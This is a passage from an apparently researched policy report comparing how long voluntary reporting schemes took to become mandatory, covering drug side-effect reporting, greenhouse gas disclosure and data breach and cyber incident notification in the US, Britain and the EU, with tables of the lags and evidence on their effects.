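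The start of company licensing didn't change the government's approach to doctors either. In October 1971 an MP asked what the government would do to encourage doctors to report. The health secretary, Sir Keith Joseph, replied that the new statutory committee's job included promoting the collection of reports (Hansard, 1971). Reporting was still voluntary for health professionals and patients at the scheme's 50th anniversary in 2014, according to *Yellow Card Scheme looks to the future at 50th anniversary forum*, by the regulator, the MHRA.

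The FDA also chose persuasion when it launched MedWatch, a simpler system for health professionals' reports, in 1993. In *Introducing MEDWatch* (1993), FDA commissioner David Kessler wrote that notifying the agency was not part of the culture of American medicine. A 1985 survey had found that only 14% of US medical schools required courses in the core skills of clinical pharmacology and choosing treatments. Kessler noted that doctors reported more often in Britain, where reporting was also voluntary.

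### How much doctors leave out

Voluntary reporting misses most side effects. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that counted reactions by a more thorough method, such as searching patients' records, and then checked how many had reached the official scheme. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported. Many of these were minor or familiar reactions, which regulators may not need to hear about. Family doctors reported serious reactions somewhat more often, but in the hospital studies that looked at serious reactions separately, the median rate of under-reporting was still about 95%.

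Even a severe reaction can go unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a rare reaction, usually to a drug, in which large areas of skin die and peel away. Canadian researchers identified 674 episodes over six years, and only 4% had been reported to the national monitoring programme, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*.

Sweden began collecting doctors' reports of side effects in 1965 and made reporting compulsory in 1975. For *Under-reporting of serious adverse drug reactions in Sweden* (2004), Bäckström, Mjörndal and Dahlqvist examined 1,349 hospital case records of patients with conditions that drugs can cause, and judged that a drug might have been responsible in 107 of them. Doctors had reported 15 of those cases, so 86% had gone unreported almost 30 years after reporting became compulsory. Metters and colleagues cite a comparison between countries that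 found reporting rates were no higher where doctors had a legal duty to report.

Neither finding rules out that mandatory reporting helps. Countries differ in how much their doctors prescribe and how easily they can file a report, and Swedish doctors might have reported even less without the law. Counts made the same way before and after 1975 would be better evidence. Still, the law did not solve the problem, because six in seven serious cases went unreported.

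Some doctors fail to report side effects because they never suspect the drug, which a law can do little to change. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland and Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives* (2022) surveyed 132 health professionals. Of the 55 who had never reported a reaction, 43 said they would have reported one if they had suspected it. The sample is small, and people tend to describe their own conduct favorably, but the finding is consistent with the difficulty Metters and colleagues saw in a duty to report suspicions.

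Making reports easier to file has worked better, at least for a time. British reports rose after 1986, when the health service put yellow cards in family doctors' prescription pads. In 1997 the regulator introduced a special form for HIV drugs that left out the patient's identity, and reports rose from 112 in the seven months before to 207 in the seven months after. But family doctors' reports later fell, from 5,578 in 2003 to 3,511 in 2012, according to the patient charity PAPAA's *Public health campaign launched by MHRA*.

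American doctors do have a legal duty to report certain events after vaccination. In the mid-1980s lawsuits were driving vaccine makers out of the market, and Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which set up a federal compensation scheme. From March 1988 the Act also required doctors and others who give vaccines to report events on an official list, such as a severe allergic reaction within a set number of days. The list partly avoids the problem of proving a suspicion, because the duty depends on what happened and when, regardless of what the doctor thinks caused it. But the Act set no penalty for failing to report, and the California report on frontier AI cited evidence of low compliance with this duty.

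Since December 2019, Canada has required hospitals, but not individual doctors, to report serious drug reactions. Hospitals are more like drug companies than doctors are, because they have records that an inspector can check.

### Counting the years

| Who had to report | Scheme began | Law adopted | Duty began | Lag to enactment | Lag to duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US makers of approved drugs | 1954 | 1962 | 1963 | 8 years | 9 years |
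| British drug companies | 1964 | 1968 | 1971 | 4 years | 7 years |
| US makers of non-prescription drugs sold without individual approval | 1954 | 2006 | 2007 | 52 years | 53 years |
| US cosmetics companies | about 1973 | 2022 | 2023 | about 49 years | about 50 years |
| US doctors, listed vaccine events | about 1978 | 1986 | 1988 | about 8 years | about 10 years |
| Swedish doctors | 1965 | 1975 | 1975 | 10 years | 10 years |
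| US doctors, drug reactions | 1954 | none by 2026 | none | at least 72 years | at least 72 years |
| British doctors, drug reactions | 1964 | none by 2026 | none | at least 62 years | at least 62 years |

The vaccine row starts with a federal monitoring system that collected reports from public clinics. In every row, the information goes to a regulator, which may publish little of it. In 2004, 40 years after Britain's Yellow Card scheme began, Metters and colleagues were still recommending that the regulator regularly publish anonymous totals from it.

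The figure for non-prescription drugs is the least certain, because the 1954 programme operated in hospitals and was not designed for products sold in shops. Counting from the launch of MedWatch in 1993 would cut the lag to enactment to 13 years. Congress took 44 years after the 1962 law to extend the existing duty to makers of non-prescription drugs, longer than the 30 years it took to extend financial reporting to large unlisted companies.

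The lag between voluntary and mandatory reporting by drug companies looks shorter in Britain than in America, mainly because Britain's voluntary scheme began after thalidomide was withdrawn in late 1961, while America's began seven years before. Measured from the withdrawal, America was faster, since Congress passed its law in less than a year and Parliament took almost seven.

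## How long did greenhouse gas reporting take to become mandatory?

Laws on greenhouse gas reporting have been much less stable than the law requiring American drug makers to report side effects, which Congress has only widened since 1963. Large industrial facilities in the United States had to start measuring their emissions for federal reports in 2010, 18 years after Congress created a voluntary registry. The federal government now wants to exempt most of them. Britain made listed companies publish their emissions about 11 years after investors began making organised requests for them. US securities regulators adopted a similar rule in 2024, but it never took effect.

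Facility reporting and company reporting need separate timelines because each had its own voluntary schemes and became law by a different route. A facility report covers one site, such as a power station or a cement works, and usually goes to an environmental regulator that already inspects the site. A company report adds up the emissions from everything the company runs, often in many countries, and is mainly for investors.

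### Factories and power stations

The Energy Policy Act of 1992 required the US Department of Energy to set up a registry where any organisation could record its emissions and its efforts to cut them. The department issued guidelines in 1994, and 108 organisations, most of them electricity companies, filed reports for the first year. Many hoped that an early record would earn them credit if Congress later limited emissions.

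Companies could report one successful project to the registry and leave out the rest of their business, and nobody had to check the figures independently. *Strategic environmental disclosure* (Kim and Lyon, 2011) compared electricity companies that took part with others that did not. The participants' total emissions rose over time, although they reported reductions to the registry, while the non-participants' emissions fell.

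Congress ordered compulsory reporting in December 2007, in a few lines of the spending law for fiscal year 2008, which is why some accounts date the mandate to 2008. The law gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) $3.5 million and 18 months to write a rule covering all sectors of the economy. The EPA issued the rule in September 2009, about three months late. In most industries, it covered facilities that emitted at least 25,000 tonnes a year of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other gases. These facilities had to start monitoring their emissions on 1 January 2010 and sent in their first reports in 2011.

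Many power stations were already reporting carbon dioxide by then, because a 1990 law against acid rain had made them monitor it along with the pollutants that cause acid rain. Their legal duty came before the voluntary registry, so the 18-year lag describes other industries better than it describes electricity.

California took half as long. Its legislature created the California Climate Action Registry in 2000, and members had to report emissions from all their operations in the state and have an outside verifier check the figures. In September 2006 Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger signed the Global Warming Solutions Act, known as AB 32, which required the California Air Resources Board (CARB) to make the largest sources report. Under the Act, CARB had to use the registry's methods where it could, and early members would not have to change their reporting significantly. The first mandatory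 reports were due in 2009.

AB 32 also committed the state to cutting its emissions to their 1990 level by 2020. Officials could not enforce a limit on emissions that nobody had measured, so reporting became mandatory as part of a larger policy. Congress never passed the national limit that the federal registry's members had expected, and the federal rule required companies to report their emissions without limiting them.

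### The attempt to end federal reporting

In September 2025 the EPA proposed to end reporting permanently for 46 of the programme's 47 source categories and to suspend reporting by the oil and gas industry until 2034. About 8,200 large emitters report under the programme, according to *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* (Chemnick, 2026). The agency has said that the programme "has no material impact on improving human health and the environment" (quoted in ESG Post, *US EPA extends greenhouse gas reporting deadline to October 2026*).

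The repeal has taken longer than the agency planned. Reports on 2025 emissions were due on 31 March 2026. EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) moved the deadline to 30 October, by which time the agency expected to have finished the repeal. The National Association of Manufacturers had asked for that delay, according to its *EPA Pushes Back GHG Reporting Deadline as It Contemplates the Program’s Future*. On 8 October, with the repeal still unfinished, EPA (2026) moved the deadline again, to 10 March 2027. Reporting is still mandatory, but almost a year after the end of 2025, no facility has had to file its report for that year.

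*Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026) describes oil and gas companies trying to weaken the rules on methane while keeping the federal reporting programme. Companies have practical uses for it. Those that claim a federal tax credit for burying carbon dioxide, for example, have relied on the programme to document how much they stored. A firm that opposed a reporting duty at the start may come to depend on it once customers and tax authorities use the data.

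### Three voluntary templates for companies

Company reporting needed an agreed way of deciding which emissions belong to which company. Two non-profit bodies, the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, published one in 2001, called the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. It sorts emissions into three scopes. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) gives the definitions that now appear in Californian law:

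- Scope 1 is emissions from sources the company owns or controls, such as its boilers and lorries.
- Scope 2 is emissions from producing the electricity, steam, heating or cooling that it buys.
- Scope 3 is all other indirect emissions, from the making of its supplies to the use of its products.

An oil company's Scope 3 total includes the exhaust from cars that burn its petrol, and is usually far larger than its Scope 1 and Scope 2 totals combined. It is also the hardest to measure, because other people hold the data.

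The Protocol gave companies a method, but the request to publish came from CDP, originally the Carbon Disclosure Project, a British non-profit organisation. In 2002 CDP sent a questionnaire to the world's 500 largest listed companies on behalf of 35 investors, and it has repeated the exercise on a growing scale since. Companies can decline to answer, but CDP publishes the names of those that decline. The count for company emissions therefore starts in 2002. Starting from the Protocol would add a year to each lag.

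The third template covers risk to the company itself. In 2015 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of central banks, finance ministries and regulators, set up the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD). Its final report, in June 2017, recommended 11 disclosures under the headings of governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. One is how the company's business would cope in different climate scenarios, including one in which warming stays at or below 2°C.

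Legislators copied these templates closely. Britain's 2013 rules required companies to report the emissions that the Protocol calls Scopes 1 and 2, and its 2022 rules follow the TCFD's headings. California's emissions law goes further and requires companies to use the Protocol's accounting standard, as Linklaters notes. Copying saves companies from keeping two sets of figures. For the first Californian reports in 2026, companies could submit data they had already given to a voluntary scheme, according to Fenwick.

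### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 gave ministers until April 2012 either to make companies report their emissions or to tell Parliament why they had not. Ministers gave Parliament their reasons, then announced in June 2012 that they would require reporting after all. Regulations made in August 2013 required quoted companies, roughly those incorporated in Britain with shares on a major exchange, to include their annual emissions in the directors' report. The duty applied to financial years ending on or after 30 September 2013, so for some companies the first year it covered was almost over when the final text appeared, although ministers had announced the requirement more than a year earlier.

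Regulations made in 2018 extended the requirement to large unlisted companies from April 2019. That extension took less than six years, compared with 30 years for the same step in American financial reporting.

TCFD reporting became compulsory even faster. In December 2020 the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's markets regulator, adopted a comply-or-explain rule for companies with a premium listing, effective for financial years starting from January 2021. Regulations made in January 2022 imposed firmer duties on listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees, and on private companies with more than 500 employees and £500 million in turnover. These applied to financial years starting on or after 6 April 2022, less than five years after the task force's final report. By then companies had been reporting emissions for almost a decade, and the new disclosures went into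 a strategic report that they already had to write.

The European Union began with a weaker requirement. A 2014 directive made listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees publish a statement on environmental and social matters, starting with the 2017 financial year. It did not require any particular emissions figure, and a company without an environmental policy could explain why it had none.

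A second directive, the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of December 2022, was far more demanding. It was meant to reach about 50,000 companies in stages, starting with the 2024 financial year for those that the 2014 directive already covered. Its detailed standards required companies to report all three scopes of emissions, unless they concluded that climate change was not material to them and explained why. Even the first stage took effect unevenly, because a directive binds companies only after their country passes its own law. Germany missed the deadline for passing one, so German companies had no legal duty to report under the new standards for 2024.

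The EU then narrowed the directive before most of the companies had filed anything. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed cutting the number covered by about 80%. In April the EU postponed the later stages by two years. The final version, agreed in December 2025 and adopted early in 2026, narrowed the directive further than the Commission had proposed, to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover. Tens of thousands of companies had spent two or three years preparing for reports they never had to file. Others, with between 500 and 1,000 employees, had already reported under the directive before the EU exempted them.

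### The American rule that never took effect

The SEC took its first step in February 2010 with guidance on how existing rules applied to climate change. Under those rules, a company might already have to tell investors about a new emissions law or the risk of flooding at its factories if the information was material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The guidance created no new duty and did not call for emissions totals.

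Twelve years passed before the SEC proposed a specific rule, in March 2022. The proposal would have made many companies report Scope 3 emissions. The final rule dropped that requirement and made only larger companies report Scope 1 and 2 emissions, and only if those emissions were material. The proposal drew more than 24,000 comments, and three Democratic commissioners voted for the final rule while two Republicans voted against it, according to the Associated Press (2026).

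Business groups and Republican-led states sued, arguing that the SEC had exceeded its powers. Environmental groups also sued, arguing that the rule did too little to protect investors. The courts combined nine petitions into one case before the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *SEC Climate Rescission* (2026).

The later dates come from the SEC's *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026). The commissioners voted for the rule on 6 March 2024 and suspended it on 4 April pending a court ruling. On 27 March 2025, after a change of president, the SEC voted to stop defending it. The agency still asked the court for a decision, but in September 2025 the judges put the case on hold until the SEC either reconsidered the rule through the normal procedure or defended it again. On 29 May 2026 the SEC proposed to withdraw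 the rule entirely, calling it a "dramatic overreach" of its legal authority.

No company ever had to comply with the rule, so voluntary reporting has not become mandatory under the definitions used here. Companies still have the general duties described in the 2010 guidance, according to Venable's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026). But those duties let each company judge which information is material and must be disclosed, which is much weaker than requiring an annual emissions figure.

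### California's two laws in court

On 7 October 2023, while the SEC was still working on its rule, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws that apply to companies doing business in the state, including those from other states. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their emissions, with Scopes 1 and 2 due from 2026 and Scope 3 from 2027. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a report on their climate-related financial risks every two years, based on the TCFD's recommendations. SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to court estimates in The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

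Business groups sued in 2024 to block California's climate disclosure laws, SB 253 and SB 261. They argued that the laws would impose massive costs (Stempel, 2026, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*) and would violate companies' First Amendment right to free speech by forcing them to make the disclosures. A district judge refused to block either law in August 2025. In November 2025, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended SB 261 about six weeks before the first reports were due but left SB 253 in effect.

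The same court gave a fuller ruling on 9 November 2026, which divided the laws by the kind of statement they require. The majority treated Scope 1 and 2 figures as commercial speech because they are facts about a company's own operations and bear on decisions to invest in it. A state may regulate commercial speech if the rule directly serves a substantial public interest, and California's interests in informing investors and cutting emissions were enough. The court rejected the state's argument that it was preventing misleading environmental claims, because the evidence did not show that companies routinely made them.

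Scope 3 figures describe the conduct of suppliers and customers, so the majority applied a much harder test, under which the state had to show a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn law. Companies would have to collect the figures from others or estimate them from industry averages, and the judges thought neither method was accurate enough to justify the burden. SB 261 failed the same test because it requires companies to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputation, and to judge how climate change should affect their plans. A frontier developer's safety framework also contains judgements about uncertain future harm, so the reasoning could matter for AI laws.

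Legislators often cite a voluntary scheme as proof that companies can manage a compulsory one. The Ninth Circuit, however, treated voluntary reporting as a less burdensome alternative and counted its availability against the Scope 3 requirement and SB 261. A successful voluntary scheme could therefore make a compulsory one harder to defend in an American court, at least where the required information goes beyond facts about the company itself.

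The reporting duty began in 2026, but it was mild. The first Scope 1 and 2 reports were due on 10 November, the day after the ruling. CARB had already moved that deadline from 10 August, and had said in December 2024 that it would use its discretion over enforcement in the first year. Companies had to give only their annual totals, and CARB also accepted statements of non-reporting, according to Fenwick.

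SB 253's requirement to report Scope 1 and 2 emissions may not last. The Ninth Circuit ruled only on whether the challengers were likely to win, and sent the case back to the district court to decide whether the law can stand without its Scope 3 provision. If it can't, the Scope 1 and 2 requirement could fall too, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). The Supreme Court could also take up the case.

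### Counting the years

Where a legislature ordered a regulator to write a reporting rule, the table uses the date of that order. Using the date of the EPA's 2009 rule instead would raise the lag to enactment for that rule from 15 years to 17.

| Who had to report | Scheme began | Law adopted | Duty began | Lag to enactment | Lag to duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US industrial facilities | 1992 | 2007 | 2010 | 15 years | 18 years |
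| Californian industrial facilities | 2000 | 2006 | 2009 | 6 years | 9 years |
| British quoted companies, emissions | 2002 | 2013 | 2013 | 11 years | 11 years |
| Large unlisted British companies, emissions | 2002 | 2018 | 2019 | 16 years | 17 years |
| British premium-listed companies, climate risk (comply or explain) | 2017 | 2020 | 2021 | 3 years | 4 years |
| Large British companies, climate risk | 2017 | 2022 | 2022 | 5 years | 5 years |
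| Large EU listed companies, general environmental statement | 2002 | 2014 | 2017 | 12 years | 15 years |
| Large EU listed companies, detailed emissions | 2002 | 2022 | 2024 | 20 years | 22 years |
| EU companies dropped before their first report | 2002 | 2022, then narrowed | none | at least 24 years | at least 24 years |
| US listed companies, SEC rule | 2002 | 2024, never in effect | none | at least 24 years | at least 24 years |
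| Large companies in California, Scopes 1 and 2 | 2002 | 2023 | 2026 | 21 years | 24 years |
| Large companies in California, climate risk | 2017 | 2023, blocked | none | at least 9 years | at least 9 years |

The company rows that start in 2002 are less certain than the facility rows. CDP wrote only to the world's 500 largest companies that year, so most of the firms that later laws covered received no questionnaire. The true lag for a medium-sized European company is probably shorter than the table shows. The 2017 rows probably understate the lag, since the task force succeeded quickly partly by building on earlier schemes.

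In the histories of company accounts and drug safety, duties set by statute nearly always took effect within three years. In climate law, however, three rows of the table show requirements that legislators or regulators adopted but companies never had to meet. A count that ended with the SEC's vote in March 2024 would have recorded a conversion after 22 years. A count made in December 2022 would have included about 50,000 European companies, most of which would never file a report.

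A reporting duty that is repealed after it takes effect still counts as a conversion from voluntary to mandatory disclosure, so the EPA's programme, which became mandatory in 2010, will count even if the agency ends it. If the repeal takes effect in 2027, the duty will have lasted about 17 years, five more than Britain's first law on company accounts. A forecast about disclosure therefore needs a date by which the duty will be in force and a separate estimate of whether it will still be in force several years later.

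### Did compulsory reporting reduce emissions?

Two studies measured what happened to emissions after reporting became compulsory. Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021) examined Britain's 2013 rule in *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*. Plants in Britain and the rest of Europe already had to report verified emissions under the EU's emissions trading system, so they could use those figures to compare British listed companies with similar companies elsewhere in Europe before and after the rule. The British companies' emissions fell by about 8% relative to the others, and their gross margins did not change significantly.

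The plants' emissions were already public before 2013. The rule added a single total for each company, in a report that its directors sign and its investors read. If the estimate is right, gathering scattered public facts in one prominent place was enough to change what companies did. But Britain also introduced an extra charge on the carbon in power stations' fuel in April 2013, so a comparison around that date has to separate the two effects.

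In *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, Tomar (2023) studied the American facilities that report their emissions to the EPA. The agency collected figures for 2010 but did not publish them until early 2012, so managers knew their own plants' emissions before they could see anyone else's. Tomar found that facilities cut their emissions by 7.9% after the data became public, and attributes the fall largely to benchmarking. Tomar's explanation is that managers could compare their plants with similar ones, and those with poor results had a reason to improve because they worried about future laws. There is little evidence from before publication because most facilities had not measured their emissions until the programme required it. Cheap natural gas was also replacing coal in those years, which would have lowered some plants' emissions anyway.

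The two estimates are close, although they come from different countries and different kinds of report. They also match the evidence that helped California in November 2026, when the Ninth Circuit credited studies showing that mandatory Scope 1 and 2 reporting had cut emissions by about 7% to 8%. The state had no such evidence for Scope 3 reporting, which no large economy had required for long enough to study, and the judges cited this gap as one reason for blocking the Scope 3 requirement.

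## How long did notification of data breaches and cyber incidents take to become mandatory?

Notification became mandatory soonest for stolen personal data, with no organised voluntary scheme beforehand. California required businesses to tell people about data breaches from July 2003, 15 months after a break-in at one of the state's own computer centres, and every other state had a similar law by 2018. Disclosure to investors took longer. US securities regulators issued guidance on cyberattacks in 2011 but did not set a deadline for reporting them until 2023. Since 1998, the federal government has encouraged companies that run essential services to share information about attacks. Congress passed a law in 2022 to make these companies report attacks, but the requirement was still not in force in early December 2026.

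### A break-in at a state data centre

On 5 April 2002 a hacker broke into the Stephen P. Teale Data Center, which held payroll records for California's state government, including the names and social security numbers of 265,000 employees. The server was outside the centre's firewall and lacked a software update that would have stopped the attack. Staff noticed the breach on 7 May, and the employees learned of it on 21 May, according to *California's Database Breach Notification Security Act* (Skinner, 2003).

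State senator Steve Peace already had a privacy bill, SB 1386, before the legislature, and he reworked it to deal with the breach. The Assembly passed it 78 to 0 and the Senate 39 to 0, according to Plural Policy's *SB 1386* (2002), and the governor signed it on 25 September.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1386* (2002) requires state agencies and anyone who does business in California to tell California residents if an unauthorised person has acquired, or probably acquired, computerised personal data that the agency or business holds about them. It applies to unencrypted data that combines a resident's name with a social security number, a driving licence number, or a bank or card number and its access code. The original law set no fixed deadline but required notice in "the most expedient time possible", and it allowed a delay if notice would impede a criminal investigation.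 Customers harmed by a violation can sue.

In June 2002, the Investment Company Institute, which represents mutual funds, declared its "strong opposition" to the bill. It told Peace that the bill would cost Californians millions of dollars a year without reducing identity theft (Investment Company Institute, 2002). Other businesses wanted to give notice only when they had proof that someone had taken the data. Skinner suggests the legislature may have refused partly because the software of the time could show that an intruder had reached a file, but not that the intruder had copied it.

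Before the law, companies usually kept quiet. In comments that Skinner quotes, a legislative committee said, "All too often events of this sort go completely unreported." Companies feared embarrassment and lost sales, and card issuers often absorbed the cost of fraud without telling the customer why. There were exceptions, such as a Canadian insurer that warned 180,000 clients in January 2003, but no trade association or public body ran a scheme that companies could join, so the lag from voluntary to mandatory notice cannot be measured in the usual way. A base rate drawn only from voluntary schemes would leave out these laws, along with every other case in which a legislature acted before such a scheme existed.

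### ChoicePoint and the other 49 states

No state followed California in passing a breach notification law in 2003 or 2004. In February 2005, ChoicePoint, a Georgia company that collected and sold personal data, told about 35,000 Californians that criminals posing as legitimate businesses had bought their records. California law required this notice. Attorneys general in other states demanded the same for their residents, who had no such right, and ChoicePoint agreed to notify about 110,000 more people. In January 2006 it agreed to pay $15 million to settle charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which by then put the number of people affected at more than 163,000.

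About 22 states passed breach notification laws in 2005 alone. The chart counts each state from the year it enacted its law, and each block represents two states.

| End of year | States with a law | |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 to 2004 | 1 | ▌ |
| 2005 | about 23 | ███████████▌ |
| 2006 | about 34 | █████████████████ |
| 2007 | about 38 | ███████████████████ |
| 2008 | about 44 | ██████████████████████ |
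| 2009 | 45 | ██████████████████████▌ |
| 2010 to 2013 | 46 | ███████████████████████ |
| 2014 to 2016 | 47 | ███████████████████████▌ |
| 2017 | 48 | ████████████████████████ |
| 2018 | 50 | █████████████████████████ |

The figures for 2005 to 2008 are approximate because a few states began with laws that covered only government agencies. South Dakota and Alabama were the last states to pass laws, a week apart in March 2018 (*Data Breach Notification Laws Now Enacted in All 50 States*, National Law Review, 2018). About 43 states acted within four years of the ChoicePoint letters, and the last six took another nine years.

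InformationWeek wrote in a guide to SB 1386 that a similar federal law was on the way. In 2009, Congress required notice of breaches of health records, but it has never passed a general breach notification law.

### How one state's law reached the whole country

SB 1386 requires businesses to notify Californian customers whose data they lose, wherever the break-in happened. Even a shop in Oregon that loses one Californian's data must notify that person. Almost every online business had some Californian customers, so the law covered companies with no office or staff in the state.

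Those companies then had to work out which of their customers lived in California, which was difficult because many had collected only email addresses and customers move. Notifying everyone was often simpler, and it avoided having to explain to customers in other states why only Californians had been warned. One law firm advised its clients to notify every affected person in the country. Skinner cites a prediction that the law "could create a de facto national disclosure policy" without any action by Congress, and ChoicePoint's experience two years later confirmed it.

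Breach notification spread across the states without a federal statute partly because companies disclosed by letter. Letters cost little to send to more people, and people in every state wanted them. A confidential filing with a state official would not spread in the same way, because a company gains little by sending copies to the other 49 states. State laws on frontier AI are also spreading without a federal statute, and they contain both kinds of disclosure duty.

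A company that notified everyone affected by a breach still had to check each state's law. According to a late draft of *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* by Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, at least 25 states required notice whenever an unauthorised person had probably acquired the data, while others required it only if harm was likely. Maximum civil penalties ranged from $10,000 in Arizona and Arkansas to $500,000 in Florida, and many states named no maximum. A 2018 chart of deadlines by the law firm Mintz includes limits of 10, 30 and 45 calendar days, and others in business days. Some states also require a report to the attorney general. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023) counted four states that require one when more than 250 residents are affected and eight that do when more than 500 are, so one breach can require several official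 reports as well as notices to the people affected.

The rules also kept changing. In 2011 California specified what a notice must contain and began requiring reports to its attorney general, and it amended the law again in 2013, 2014, 2015 and 2019. By 2018, Mintz's privacy lawyers had been updating their table of state laws for nearly ten years. Most of the patchwork's cost is this kind of legal work. The burden is greatest for small companies with customers in many states, because they have to learn the same rules as large ones but have fewer sales to spread the cost over.

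Businesses pressed for a single national law to replace the state ones, but privacy groups feared that it would be weaker. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, testified in Congress in 2009 against overriding state laws because states had been producing new consumer protections, according to EPIC's *California Passes Updated Data Breach Legislation* (2011). Overriding the state laws would therefore have lost the support of privacy groups, but a federal law that didn't do so would have given businesses little relief.

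### Did the letters reduce identity theft?

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, found that adopting a law reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. Because states adopted the laws at different times, they could compare changes in identity theft in states that had adopted a law with changes in states that did not yet have one. They used victims' complaints to the FTC from 2002 to 2009, grouped by state and half-year (800 observations), and controlled for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes.

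The effect on identity theft as a whole is smaller. Data breaches caused at most 35% of the thefts whose origin was known, so a 6.1% reduction in those thefts lowers the total by at most about 2%. Schneier (2009), in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, cited a similar figure from an earlier version of the study. A 2008 version had found no statistically significant effect, and one newspaper headline reported this as a finding that the laws did not work. *Please read more carefully* objected that the data might not have been good enough to show an effect.

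The design probably misses some of the benefit. If companies wrote to everyone after 2005, people in Alabama were receiving letters years before the state had a law, but the comparison counts them as unprotected. Letters may also have prompted more victims to complain to the FTC. The design could also overstate the benefit, because many states gave consumers the right to freeze their credit files in the same years, and some of the fall may be due to those laws. Kesari's *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* used a different method and data from 2000 onwards, and found that whether the laws work depends on their provisions, which differ on enforcement and on whether regulators must also be notified.

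Legislators hoped that the fear of losing customers would make companies protect data better. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) later tested that idea in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, which studied 302 Home Depot shops around September 2014, when the home improvement chain admitted that criminals had stolen details of 56 million payment cards. They compared 188 shops that had a branch of its main rival, Lowe's, within three miles with 114 that did not. Angry customers could switch most easily in the first group, but the study found no difference in sales or visits over the following ten weeks. The sales estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of around 16%, but the visits estimate rules out a fall much above 5%. A study of one retailer is not conclusive, but if shoppers overlooked this breach, they seem unlikely to punish a company for a smaller one.

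### Telling investors about a cyberattack

Shareholders can't learn from a company's letters to customers whether an attack has damaged the company. In October 2011, the SEC's staff issued guidance explaining how companies' general disclosure duties applied to cyberattacks. Like the SEC's 2010 climate guidance, it added no new duty or deadline.

The commissioners issued guidance of their own in February 2018, a few months after the credit bureau Equifax revealed that hackers had taken data on more than 140 million Americans. They advised companies to make sure news of an attack reached the people who decide on disclosure, and warned insiders not to trade on the news before it was public. Two months later, the company formerly called Yahoo agreed to pay a $35 million penalty for waiting almost two years to tell investors about a huge breach in 2014. The general duty to disclose could therefore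 lead to a penalty, but the penalty came long after investors could have used the information.

On 26 July 2023 the SEC voted 3–2 to require listed companies to file a public notice within four business days of deciding that a cyber incident is material. A company must make that decision "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. The US attorney general can postpone a notice that would put national security or public safety at substantial risk. Most companies had to comply from 18 December 2023, and smaller ones from June 2024.

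In November 2023, a month before the rule took effect, the ransomware gang AlphV complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had failed to file a notice. In May 2025, five banking associations asked the SEC to repeal the rule, partly because extortionists could use it to threaten victims.

Companies continued to make voluntary disclosures alongside mandatory ones. Some early filers used the new form for attacks they had not found to be material. In May 2024 a senior SEC official asked companies to put such voluntary notices under a different heading, so that investors could tell them from mandatory ones.

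### Telling the government

In May 1998 President Bill Clinton signed a directive that encouraged industries to set up information sharing and analysis centres, where companies warn each other about attacks. Financial firms opened the first in 1999. Members could share as much or as little as they liked, and many worried that what they shared would be used against them in court. In December 2015, seventeen years after the directive, Congress responded with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which protects companies from lawsuits when they share technical signs of an attack but still does not oblige them to share anything. Companies like this arrangement, and in November 2026 associations of infrastructure operators asked Congress to renew the law for another ten years (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*).

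Two attacks changed the argument over mandatory reporting. In December 2020 the security company FireEye discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in SolarWinds software that many federal departments used. FireEye chose to disclose what it had found, which is how the government learned that its networks were exposed. On 7 May 2021 criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline, which shut down the main fuel pipeline to the US East Coast for several days and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. Colonial told the FBI but did not contact the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), whose job is to warn other possible targets.

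Regulators that already had power over an industry acted first. Within three weeks of the Colonial Pipeline attack in May 2021, the Transportation Security Administration ordered operators of critical pipelines to report incidents to CISA within 12 hours, a limit it later relaxed to 24. In November 2021 the federal bank regulators issued a rule requiring banks to report serious incidents within 36 hours, starting in May 2022.

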